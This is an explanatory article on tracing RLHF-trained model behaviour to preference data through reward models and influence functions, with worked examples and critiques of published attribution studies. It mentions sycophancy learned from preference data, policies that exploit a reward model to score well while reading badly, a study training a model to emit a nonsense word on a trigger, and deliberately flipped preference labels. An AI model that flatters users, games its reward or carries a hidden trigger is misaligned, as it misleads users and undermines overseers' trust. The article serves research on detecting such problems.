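# Tracing the behaviour of RLHF-trained models back to preference data through a learned reward model

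## How preference data train a model, and what an influence function measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers still use it for qualities that are hard to define with rules, such as tone and helpfulness.

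Models trained this way can pick up unintended habits, such as agreeing with a user's false claim. Training data attribution is the field that studies which training examples, in this case comparisons, produced a given behaviour. Its best-known tool is the influence function, a formula that estimates how a model's output would change if one training example were given slightly more weight.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

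RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. To create one, developers take a network trained to continue web text and train it further on prompts paired with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 examples for this step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

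The unit of human feedback is the preference pair, written z: a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x,y). To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y_w depends only on the gap between the two scores:

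P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training adjusts the reward model's weights φ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

ℓ(z, φ) = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. Lambert notes that most developers train on each pair only once because further passes lead to overfitting.

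The language model now becomes the policy, a probability distribution π_θ over responses with weights θ. Its starting point stays frozen as the reference policy π_ref. Reinforcement learning looks for the θ that maximises

(expected reward) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy π_ref, where it started. It is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a policy trained to maximise the score without a penalty tends to produce responses that score well but read badly. The best policy has an exact formula, but in practice developers approach it by gradient steps.

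Two common algorithms for this are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In both, the policy generates responses, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage, a number for how much better the response did than expected, and changes θ in proportion to the advantage times ∇log π_θ(y|x). This makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. PPO estimates the expected reward with an additional network that predicts the remaining reward at each token. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For example, four responses with rewards 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Both algorithms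 also limit how far one batch can shift a token's probability. After typically one to four gradient steps, the updated policy generates new rollouts.

RLHF is now one stage among several. The open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about a million preference pairs. It then applied a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. As of 2026, leading models go through many rounds of such training, and developers of reasoning models often turn off the KL penalty. Some recipes skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does.

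### What happens when one example counts slightly more

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into wider use in machine learning. Their derivation covers any model whose weights minimise an average loss over a fixed set of n examples. A reward model is roughly of this type, so φ can stand for the weights and z for one example. The average loss is

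R(φ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(z_i, φ)

Let φ̂ be the weights at the minimum, where the slope is zero: ∇R(φ̂) = 0. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(φ) + ε·ℓ(z, φ). The minimum shifts to φ̂ + Δ, and the slope of the new objective has to vanish there:

∇R(φ̂ + Δ) + ε·∇ℓ(z, φ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small ε the shift is small too, and one can expand around φ̂. The first term becomes ∇R(φ̂) + H·Δ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. The second becomes ε·∇ℓ(z, φ̂), plus a product of ε and Δ that is small enough to drop. Because ∇R(φ̂) is zero, only H·Δ + ε·∇ℓ(z, φ̂) ≈ 0 remains, and so

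Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, φ̂)

The weights are rarely of interest in themselves. Take any number f that depends on them, for instance the score of one particular response. By the chain rule, f changes per unit of ε by

−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

This is the influence of z on f. Deleting z means setting ε to −1/n, so multiplying the influence by −1/n predicts the effect of deletion without retraining.

The factor ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example z. It is large when the model fits the example badly, so surprising examples have more influence than typical ones. H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data. It makes the shift in the weights small in directions where H is large, because moving that way would worsen the fit to many other examples, and allows a larger shift where H is small. ∇f converts the shift in the weights into a change in the measured quantity. Koh and Liang confirmed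 that H⁻¹ matters, using a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a new 7, but including it showed that many of those images made recognition worse.

The derivation relies on four conditions:

1. The dataset is fixed and does not depend on the weights.
2. The loss is a sum with one term for each example, so that "z counts slightly more" means multiplying one term.
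3. Training ended at a minimum.
4. The Hessian at that minimum has an inverse, which rules out directions in which the loss is flat.

A reward model with a single weight makes the formula concrete. Suppose a response scores φ if it agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the user. Ten preference pairs each set an agreeing response against a correcting one. In six the labeller chose agreement and in four correction. The average loss is lowest where σ(φ) = 0.6, which gives φ̂ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The Hessian is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The slope of the loss is −0.4 for a pair that favours agreement and +0.6 for one that favours correction. With φ itself as the measured quantity, ∇f is 1, and the influences are 0.4/0.24 ≈ 1.67 and −0.6/0.24 = −2.5. A pair from the minority therefore counts for more than one from the majority. With so few pairs it is easy to refit the model and compare:

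| Pairs deleted | Predicted change in φ | Actual change in φ |
|---|---|---|
| One favouring agreement | −0.167 | −0.182 |
| One favouring correction | +0.250 | +0.288 |
| Three favouring correction | +0.750 | +1.386 |
| All four favouring correction | +1.000 | No minimum: φ grows without limit |

With a thousand pairs in the same proportions, the predicted change from deleting one pair that favours agreement is −0.001667 and the actual change is −0.001668. The formula is therefore very accurate for deleting one example among many, but inaccurate for deleting a large share of the data. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) addresses the problem in the third row with a second-order correction for groups of examples.

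Neural networks generally violate the third and fourth conditions, because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well and developers stop training early. Reward models also have a flat direction, since adding a constant to every score leaves every loss unchanged. The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with G + λI, where G is an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature and λ is a small positive number. The damped matrix always has an inverse, but damping changes what the formula estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that it estimates how the finished network would move if one changed the weight on z while penalising any departure from its present weights and outputs. This is a more local effect than that of training without z from the beginning.

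The distinction affects how to interpret the early successes. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network that had not reached a minimum, and their predictions still correlated at 0.86 with the measured effects of deleting examples. But the network had only 2,616 weights, and they continued training from the weights already learned, so their test was close to the local question. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that, for larger networks, several studies found influence functions a poor match for actual retraining.

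### Making the formula affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, put the Bradley-Terry loss into the formula and applied it to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, Meta's language model with 8 billion weights. They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. That still left 42 million trainable weights, so the Hessian had about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries.

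To save computation, one calculates ∇f · H⁻¹ once for each behaviour and then takes its dot product with the gradient of every training example. Koh and Liang computed ∇f · H⁻¹ iteratively, which can take thousands of steps on large models, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Newer methods approximate the matrix H instead.

Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC) treats the layers of the network as independent and, within each layer, treats the incoming activations as independent of the gradients at the layer's output. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has about M × P weights, so its block of the Hessian has about (M × P)² entries. Under these assumptions the block factors into two matrices, one roughly M × M and the other P × P, which take little computation to invert. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the directions given by this factoring but remeasures the curvature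 along each one. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion weights, but they searched only part of the pretraining data and left fine-tuning on human preferences to later work. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025) found that EK-FAC gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation among the methods it compared, though on a language model of only about 1.6 million weights.

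*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Hessian with an average of one simple matrix per example, the product of the example's gradient with itself. The exact inverse of this average, with damping, requires averaging the matrices, adding the damping and then inverting the result. DataInf instead adds damping to each matrix, inverts each one separately and averages the inverses. Each separate inverse has a closed form, so the calculation reduces to dot products between gradients, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. Averaging after inversion introduces an error. In the ten-pair example, with the damping that Kwon and colleagues use, the correct inverse is 3.79 and DataInf's is 4.30. With a single weight, the error rescales all influences by the same factor, but with many weights it can also change their order. The proven bound on the error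 grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer, so the method suits LoRA, which trains relatively few weights per layer.

The gradients also take up space. One gradient in the Llama-3 reward model occupies 160 megabytes, so a training set of 15,000 preference pairs would need 2.4 terabytes. Min and colleagues shuffle and randomly project each gradient, then add up its entries in bins. This shrinks each gradient to 256 kilobytes and the whole set to about 4 gigabytes, while approximately preserving the dot products that DataInf needs. Other work compresses gradients further, for instance to one-bit projections in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026).

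TracIn avoids the Hessian. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step on z. With learning rate η, the step moves the weights by −η·∇ℓ(z) and therefore changes f by about −η·∇f·∇ℓ(z). Summing these changes over the steps that used z gives its total effect. This does not require training to have ended at a minimum. The exact derivation does assume plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. In practice people sum over a few saved checkpoints, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this can reduce accuracy. TracIn also lacks the correction for the rest of the data that H⁻¹ supplies. In tests on RoBERTa, a smaller language model, Kwon and colleagues found that DataInf came closer to the exact damped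 formula than plain gradient products did. However, that comparison measured only closeness to the formula, and a method can match the formula closely without predicting what retraining does.

### Checking scores by retraining

The most direct test is counterfactual retraining, in which researchers delete some examples, train the model again and see what changed. Retraining a large model separately for every example is infeasible, as *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) observes, so researchers remove examples in groups. They rank the examples by influence score, remove, say, the top few hundred, and retrain. They then compare the result with what happens when they remove the same number at random. Without this control, they couldn't tell whether the effect came from the choice of examples or just from the smaller dataset.

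The linear datamodelling score tests the influence scores as a whole. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each and record the quantity of interest. They also predict that quantity for each subset by adding up the influence scores of its members. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured values. A score of 1 means that the predictions rank the subsets correctly, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* uses 100 subsets, each containing half the training text, for the small language model GPT-2. This requires 100 training runs, for which the study relied on results that others had already released.

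The linear datamodelling score compares only ranks, so it does not detect errors in the size of the predicted effects. In the ten-pair example, a subset of five pairs yields a larger φ when it contains more pairs favouring agreement, and the predictions rise in the same order. The score is therefore a perfect 1, even though the formula predicted barely half the true effect of deleting three pairs. The order may be enough for finding suspicious data, but deciding how much data to remove also requires accurate effect sizes.

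As of 2026, researchers can compute influence scores for models with billions of weights, but it is less clear how much the scores mean. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant and distracting text makes attribution worse. Even scores that predict retraining well can be hard to interpret. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a training example can score highly because it shares a feature with the behaviour that merely tends to occur alongside the property of interest. If the responses that agree with false claims also happen to be long, the top-scoring preference pairs may be the ones that taught the reward model to favour length.

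## Why the influence formula does not apply directly to the trained policy

The influence formula suits a reward model fairly well, because each preference pair has its own term in the loss. But chatbot users see the policy's responses, not the reward model's scores. They therefore care about how the final policy would behave if developers removed one preference pair, refitted the reward model, and reran reinforcement learning.

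To state this exactly, let g(x,y) be a behaviour measure, a number computed from a response. It could be 1 if the response agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the user. Let B(D) be the average of g over a fixed set of test prompts, with responses from a policy trained on the preference dataset D. The effect of removing the pair z is then

Δ(z) = E[B(D without z)] − E[B(D)]

The expectation averages over random seeds, which determine the data order and the sampled rollouts. Everything else is the same in both terms, including the reference policy, the reinforcement learning prompts, β and the number of training steps.

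The ten-pair example is small enough to calculate Δ(z). Six pairs favour the agreeing response and four the correcting one, so the fitted reward for agreeing is φ̂ = ln 1.5. Suppose that the reference policy agrees half the time and that β is 0.5. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formula for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty:

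π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here the odds of agreeing are e^(φ̂/β) = 1.5² = 2.25, so the policy agrees 69% of the time. Removing one correcting pair would raise φ̂ to ln 2 and the agreement rate to 80%, so Δ(z) is about +11 percentage points for a correcting pair. Removing one agreeing pair would lower the rate to 61%, so Δ(z) is about −8 points for an agreeing pair. Attribution methods are meant to estimate Δ(z) without retraining.

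### The pair has no term in the policy's objective

The derivation of the influence formula begins by giving one term of the loss slightly more weight. The policy's objective consists of rewards and a KL penalty, and has no term for a preference pair z. With the reward model held fixed, the objective's derivative with respect to the weight on z is exactly zero, so the formula would give every pair an influence of zero. In the example, one could delete all ten pairs after fitting φ̂ and the policy would still agree 69% of the time. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025), which studies how RLHF affects traits such as toxicity and truthfulness, states that "we cannot directly perform attribution on the language model".

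Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, ran into the same problem when they tried to make a policy unlearn misleading pairs. A pair compares two responses, whereas a policy produces one, so they had to change the reward model first and then fine-tune the policy. The difference in format could be overcome with the DPO loss, which evaluates a policy on a pair and can be calculated for any policy. But PPO and GRPO do not minimise this loss, so its gradients would not show how the pair affected the policy during training.

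All of the pair's influence on Δ(z) has to pass through the reward model's weights φ. If ε is the extra weight on z, the chain rule gives

dB/dε = ∇_θB · (dθ̂/dφ) · (dφ̂/dε)

The standard formula gives dφ̂/dε, the shift in the reward model, and ∇_θB converts a shift in the policy's weights into a change in behaviour. The standard formula does not give dθ̂/dφ, which describes how the trained policy changes when the reward model changes.

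### Two networks need two Hessians

Suppose for now that reinforcement learning ends at a minimum of a smooth loss L(θ, φ), the negative of the policy's objective. The slope of L with respect to θ is zero there. A small change in φ makes it non-zero, and θ has to move until it vanishes again. The same expansion as for a single network gives dθ̂/dφ = −L_θθ⁻¹ · L_θφ. Here L_θθ is the policy's own Hessian, and L_θφ contains the cross-derivatives, which describe how the slope in θ changes with φ. Combined with the formula for the reward model, this gives

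dθ̂/dε = L_θθ⁻¹ · L_θφ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) derives an expression of this form for networks pretrained on one task and fine-tuned on another. In its experiments, the predicted effects of pretraining examples correlated well with the actual effects. The calculation needs only matrix-vector products, as it does for a single network. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* extends the approach to language models. A second network therefore adds computation and another source of error, but does not rule out an estimate.

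In the ten-pair example, let θ be the log-odds of agreeing, so that dθ̂/dφ is 1/β = 2. The chain rule predicts that removing a correcting pair raises the agreement rate by 10.7 percentage points, and the true rise is 10.8. For an agreeing pair, it predicts a fall of 7.1 points, and the true fall is 8.3. The first prediction is so close partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancel. The reward rises by more than the formula predicts, but the agreement rate responds less to the reward as it approaches 100%.

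### The policy generates its own training data

Chen and colleagues could treat the fine-tuning data as fixed, but in reinforcement learning the training data are rollouts from the policy. A slightly different reward model changes the advantages in the first batch and therefore the first update. The updated policy then generates different responses, which lead to a different second update. By the end of the run, the policies with and without z may have trained on entirely different text.

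RLHF trains the policy on responses sampled from the policy itself, which violates the condition that the dataset does not depend on the weights. Expected reward can still be differentiated, because it is an average over all possible responses weighted by their probabilities, as long as those probabilities vary smoothly with θ. The difficulty is that an actual training run uses only a finite sample of responses. An estimate that reuses the recorded rollouts ignores how later responses would change with the weights. Generating fresh rollouts accounts for that change but requires more computation.

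### Reinforcement learning rarely ends at a minimum

Developers often decide when to stop training based on how the model performs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, released the checkpoint from iteration 29 of its reinforcement learning run. Others train for longer, as in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which ran PPO roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty. So how badly this condition fails varies between runs.

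PPO also clips the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities at a set limit. Once the ratio passes the limit in the direction that the advantage favours, the gradient for that response drops to zero. Removing a preference pair can push a response across the limit and change the update abruptly, which a derivative cannot predict. Because each batch has its own clipped objective, the run as a whole does not minimise any single function.

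Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy is almost useless for attribution. It always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so a small change in the scores has no effect unless it changes which response ranks first. The trained policy's behaviour depends largely on how far training progressed.

Damping already handles some of this for ordinary networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Two are approximation errors, one from treating the response as linear and the other from inverting the matrix inexactly. The other three arise because the formula estimates the more local effect that Grosse and colleagues describe. It starts from the finished weights, stays near them, and leaves out whatever the network would have gained from further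 training anyway.

On tasks from regression to language modelling, the three differences in the question accounted for most of the mismatch, and in most networks the approximation errors were at least ten times smaller. But this work used only fixed datasets, and Δ(z) is explicitly about training again from the reference policy.

The version of the formula that Bae and colleagues recommend also requires a loss that is convex (curves upwards everywhere) in the network's outputs. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex, but the policy's objective is not, because it contains the probabilities of responses, which are S-shaped functions of the network's outputs. The version that works for the reward model therefore may not work for the policy.

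### What the exact answer costs

Measuring Δ(z) directly takes two training runs for each pair, one for the reward model and one for the policy, plus a baseline. Doing this once is not enough, because results can vary with the random seed. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion weights to produce a nonsense word in response to a trigger. Three runs with identical settings but different seeds produced the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

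The standard deviation of those results is 30 percentage points. If that were typical, detecting an effect of 10 points at two standard errors would take about 72 runs with the data in question and 72 without. Three runs and 20 test prompts give only a rough estimate of the spread, and averaging over more prompts would reduce the spread somewhat. But a single preference pair among tens of thousands probably has an effect far smaller than 10 points, and detecting an effect one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many runs.

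The reward model also varies between seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The models' accuracy on held-out comparisons was almost the same, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, which is the relevant case here because a refit without z would share its pretraining with the original. Still, refitting with a new seed can change the policy even if no pair is removed.

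The only absolute obstacle is that a pair's influence cannot be computed from the policy's objective while φ stays fixed, however much computation is available. The second Hessian and the repeated runs are obstacles because they require a lot of computation, and without a minimum the formula approximates something other than Δ(z).

Self-generated data are an intermediate case. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that recorded data are not enough, in general, to determine how a learner would have turned out if one interaction had counted less, because the learner would then have collected different data. They are enough if the learner affects future data only through known action probabilities and the original learner had some chance of taking every action that the altered one would take. Reinforcement learning on single prompts roughly fits these conditions, since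 a language model's probabilities are known and the reward model can score any response. Rege's result concerns single interactions rather than preference pairs, but it suggests that the obstacle here is statistical and not one of principle.

### A reward is fixed only up to a constant for each prompt

The effect of z on the score of a single response is hard to interpret, because one can add a constant C(x) to every score for a prompt x without changing the Bradley-Terry loss. The constant can differ between prompts because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt. For example, scores of 3 and 2 fit a comparison exactly as well as scores of 103 and 102. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this makes the scores of different reward models incomparable. To address this, they add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores towards zero.

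The constant does not affect which policy is best, because it raises every policy's expected reward by the same amount. In the formula for π*, it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general result. In GRPO, the constant cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean reward, while in PPO the network that predicts reward has to learn it.

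A change in one response's score may therefore not reflect a change in behaviour. Suppose that refitting without z raises the score of an agreeing response from 2 to 3. If the score of the correcting response also rises by 1, the best policy remains the same, so the increase does not show that z had lowered the policy's tendency to agree. The informative quantity for attribution is the gap between two responses' scores, or a response's score relative to the average for its prompt.

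Liu, Xu and colleagues skip this step. They reason that if the policy gave a certain response, the reward model must have scored it highly, so they look for the preference pairs that explain the high score. But the score may be high only because of C(x), and the response may be common only because the reference policy already gave it a high probability.

Multiplying the scores does change the best policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This matters because some developers rescale rewards before reinforcement learning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, adjusted them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the ten-pair example, this would turn the rewards for agreeing and correcting into +1 and −1 for any positive φ̂. Removing one pair would then change the reward model but not the policy. With many kinds of prompt, rescaling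 removes only the change in the overall spread of the scores.

### One pair can act by several routes

Δ(z) holds the reference policy fixed, but the pair z may also have been used to train that policy. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on the preferred responses from the same comparisons that they used to train the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on preferred responses when the model that generated them is unavailable. Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned on preferred responses for one of their tasks, but avoided the overlap by using half of the comparisons for the reward model and the other half for the policy. The preferred response does have its own term in the supervised fine-tuning loss, so the standard formula applies to that stage.

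The same preference pair can have opposite effects on the policy through supervised fine-tuning and through the reward model. If the preferred response is mildly toxic and the rejected one is worse, supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate mild toxicity, while the reward model learns to penalise toxicity. Li and colleagues suggest this explains why toxicity barely changed overall in their experiments. A method that traces influence only through the reward model would miss the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

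*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes two less obvious ways the reward model can affect the policy. OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose which supervised checkpoint to start from, and its weights to initialise the network that predicts reward in PPO. Initialisation would not affect the final network if later training always reached the same minimum, as Chen and colleagues point out, but neural network training seldom does.

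InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. If a labeller ranked A above B and B above C, deleting the comparison of A with C removes little information, because the other two imply it. Deleting one comparison can therefore have almost no effect even if the ranking as a whole has a large one. Removing the entire ranking would be a more meaningful test.

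Preference pairs can also influence which pairs are collected later. In one version of the 2019 OpenAI study, people kept comparing new responses from the policy, and the researchers periodically retrained the reward model on these comparisons. An early pair therefore affected which responses people compared later. Rerunning training with the old comparisons would leave out this effect, and including it would require new human judgements.

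Finally, a dataset can contribute prompts without contributing preferences. *Rufus-Air* took its reinforcement learning prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons, but used an existing open reward model and did not use the HH-RLHF labels. Tracing that policy's behaviour to human preferences therefore requires the data used to train the open reward model.

### Five responses to the obstacle

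Researchers have dealt with the missing link between pairs and policy in five ways:

1. **Reward model only:** measure a pair's influence on the reward model and assume that the policy follows, as Min and colleagues and Li and colleagues do.
2. **Both stages:** estimate how the policy responds to the reward model and multiply the two effects.
3. **No reward model:** train the policy on the pairs directly with DPO, which gives each pair its own term in the policy's loss.
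4. **Rollouts:** trace behaviour to the responses rewarded during reinforcement learning, as *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) does, and leave the preference pairs aside.
5. **Patterns:** look for features that many preferred responses share instead of scoring single comparisons.

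## Measuring influence on the reward model only

The simplest way around the obstacle is to measure influence only on the reward model, whose loss does have a term for each preference pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and statisticians developed influence functions for regression, among other problems.

There is also a good argument for measuring influence on the reward model. Apart from supervised fine-tuning and other side routes, a preference pair can affect the policy only through the reward model's scores. If the pair widens the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt by d, it multiplies their relative odds in the best policy by e^(d/β), and if it changes no such gap, it has no effect on that policy. In the ten-pair example, the reward for agreeing and the agreement rate always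 moved in the same direction. Refitting a reward model also takes less compute than refitting a policy, so researchers can check their influence scores by retraining, and developers can correct bad labels before reinforcement learning begins.

On this view, one needs only a quantity f, computed from the reward model, that can stand in for behaviour, so one doesn't need to estimate Δ(z) itself. The choice of f largely determines what the influence scores mean.

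### Test pairs made from the policy's responses

Li and colleagues wanted to explain changes they had measured in actual policies. They trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, using about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. After supervised fine-tuning, each model went through PPO or, separately, DPO. For PPO, they used a public reward model with 6 billion weights, which had been fitted to the same comparisons and predicted 69% of held-out choices correctly.

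They tested each model before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after the final step. The changes below are averages over the four models and over PPO and DPO:

| Trait | Test | Overall change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognising 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% better | Both |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreeing with 1,152 biased statements | 150% more | Supervised fine-tuning |
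| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% less accurate | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Revealing private details in 1,800 prompts | 12% more leakage | PPO or DPO |

With PPO, the share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3%. The rate of agreement with biased statements rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, but most of that rise came before the reward model was used. Attribution on the reward model alone would therefore miss the main source of the largest change in the study. Li and colleagues avoid this by calculating separate scores for supervised fine-tuning, using its own loss.

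For the PPO stage, they built each test pair from the policy's responses to the same benchmark prompt before and after the training step, and treated the two as a preference pair. They then used DataInf with the Bradley-Terry loss to estimate how each training pair had affected the reward model's loss on these test pairs. This choice of f is sensible because both responses answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant C(x) cancels, and because the policy actually produces these responses.

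The sign of the scores is less clear. The published definition puts the earlier response in the place of the preferred one. Taken literally, this means that a pair with a positive contribution score would have worked against the observed change. Li and colleagues instead interpret a positive score as working towards the change, which requires the later response to be the preferred one.

One justification given for using DataInf is that the losses are all convex. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the reward difference, but the influence formula uses its curvature in the network's weights. Suppose a reward difference is the product of two weights, a·b, so that the loss is −log σ(ab). At a = b = 0, the loss curves downwards if both weights change by the same amount and upwards if they change by opposite amounts, so it is not convex in the weights. LoRA has this structure, since the matrix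 it adds to each layer is a product of two smaller ones. DataInf still gives an answer, because its damped matrix always has an inverse, but convexity in the reward difference does not guarantee that the answer matches retraining.

Li and colleagues also approximated the weights. They had trained all the weights in their models, but DataInf's error bound is lower with LoRA, so they took the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning and kept only its four strongest directions in each layer. Full fine-tuning can change a layer in thousands of directions, so the scores describe a simplified version of the network.

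The summary score for a stage is the average influence over the training data, with its sign reversed, divided by the largest absolute influence score. This average has a problem even when the influence scores are computed exactly. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, and so do the influence scores, because they are proportional to those gradients. In the ten-pair example, six influences of 1.67 and four of −2.5 cancel, although the ten pairs determine the reward completely. The averages reported for PPO, which range from −0.017 to 0.113, can differ from zero only because the simplified reward model was not at a minimum. They are therefore closer to a forecast of the effect of further training on the same data than to a measure of the effect the data has already had.

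Li and colleagues argue that the match between these averages and the benchmark results "cross-validates" their method. Comparing supervised fine-tuning with PPO on bias, truthfulness and privacy in each of the four models gives 12 comparisons, and in 11 of them the stage that they hold mainly responsible has the higher average. But each stage has its own loss and scaling, so the sizes of the averages are not really comparable. The averages also tend to be higher for the two smaller models, which Li and colleagues attribute to their having fewer weights. That cannot explain the PPO scores, because all four policies used the same reward model.

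Li and colleagues also picked out training pairs that looked harmful to a human reader and found that most had the expected scores. Searching the whole dataset by score and then judging the results blind would have given stronger evidence. They suggest removing harmful pairs but did not retrain without them, so their evidence doesn't show that the high-scoring pairs caused the changes. Another possible explanation is that the policies' responses became more predictable at each stage, a narrowing that Li and colleagues think contributed to the loss of trustworthiness.

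### Validation sets that target one bias

Min and colleagues start from a bias they want to find rather than a change in a policy. Their f is the reward model's loss on a validation set of separate preference pairs whose labels they trust. A training pair with a positive score raises that loss, so it is suspect.

Measured influence depends heavily on which pairs the validation set contains. If a labeller always prefers the longer response, training on those labels makes the reward model worse on validation pairs where the better response is shorter, but may improve it on pairs where the better response is longer. In a set with both kinds, the two effects partly cancel. Min and colleagues therefore tested for length bias using only the 2,629 validation pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response. For sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement with the user, they used 171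 pairs in which people had preferred the less sycophantic response.

They then planted biased labels in two training sets of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. To create a length bias, they marked the longer response as preferred in every pair in a fifth of the data, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. To create a sycophancy bias, they had two language models rate the sycophancy of every response from 1 to 5. They reversed the label wherever the preferred response was less sycophantic than the other by under 1.5 points, which affected 4.17% of pairs. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.62 between two humans.

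The reward model was the version of Llama-3-8B described earlier. Min and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reversed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unreversed one, where 0.5 is chance. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. The best of four simpler statistics, based on the reward model's confidence or on distances between its internal activations, reached 0.62 for length and 0.59 for sycophancy. Compressing the reward model's gradients made the influence calculation about 2.5 times faster and barely affected detection.

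These results are good, but users would still have to check many correctly labelled pairs. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the reversed length labels would also flag 34% of the other pairs. Of the roughly 5,500 flagged pairs, about one in seven would be a planted error, compared with one in fifteen in the whole dataset. The baselines also omit the obvious rule of flagging every pair whose preferred response is longer, which would catch all the planted errors. If the other training pairs resemble the validation data, where people preferred the longer response 57% of the time, this rule would have an AUC of about 0.7. Influence functions would then still beat it, but by less than they beat the published baselines.

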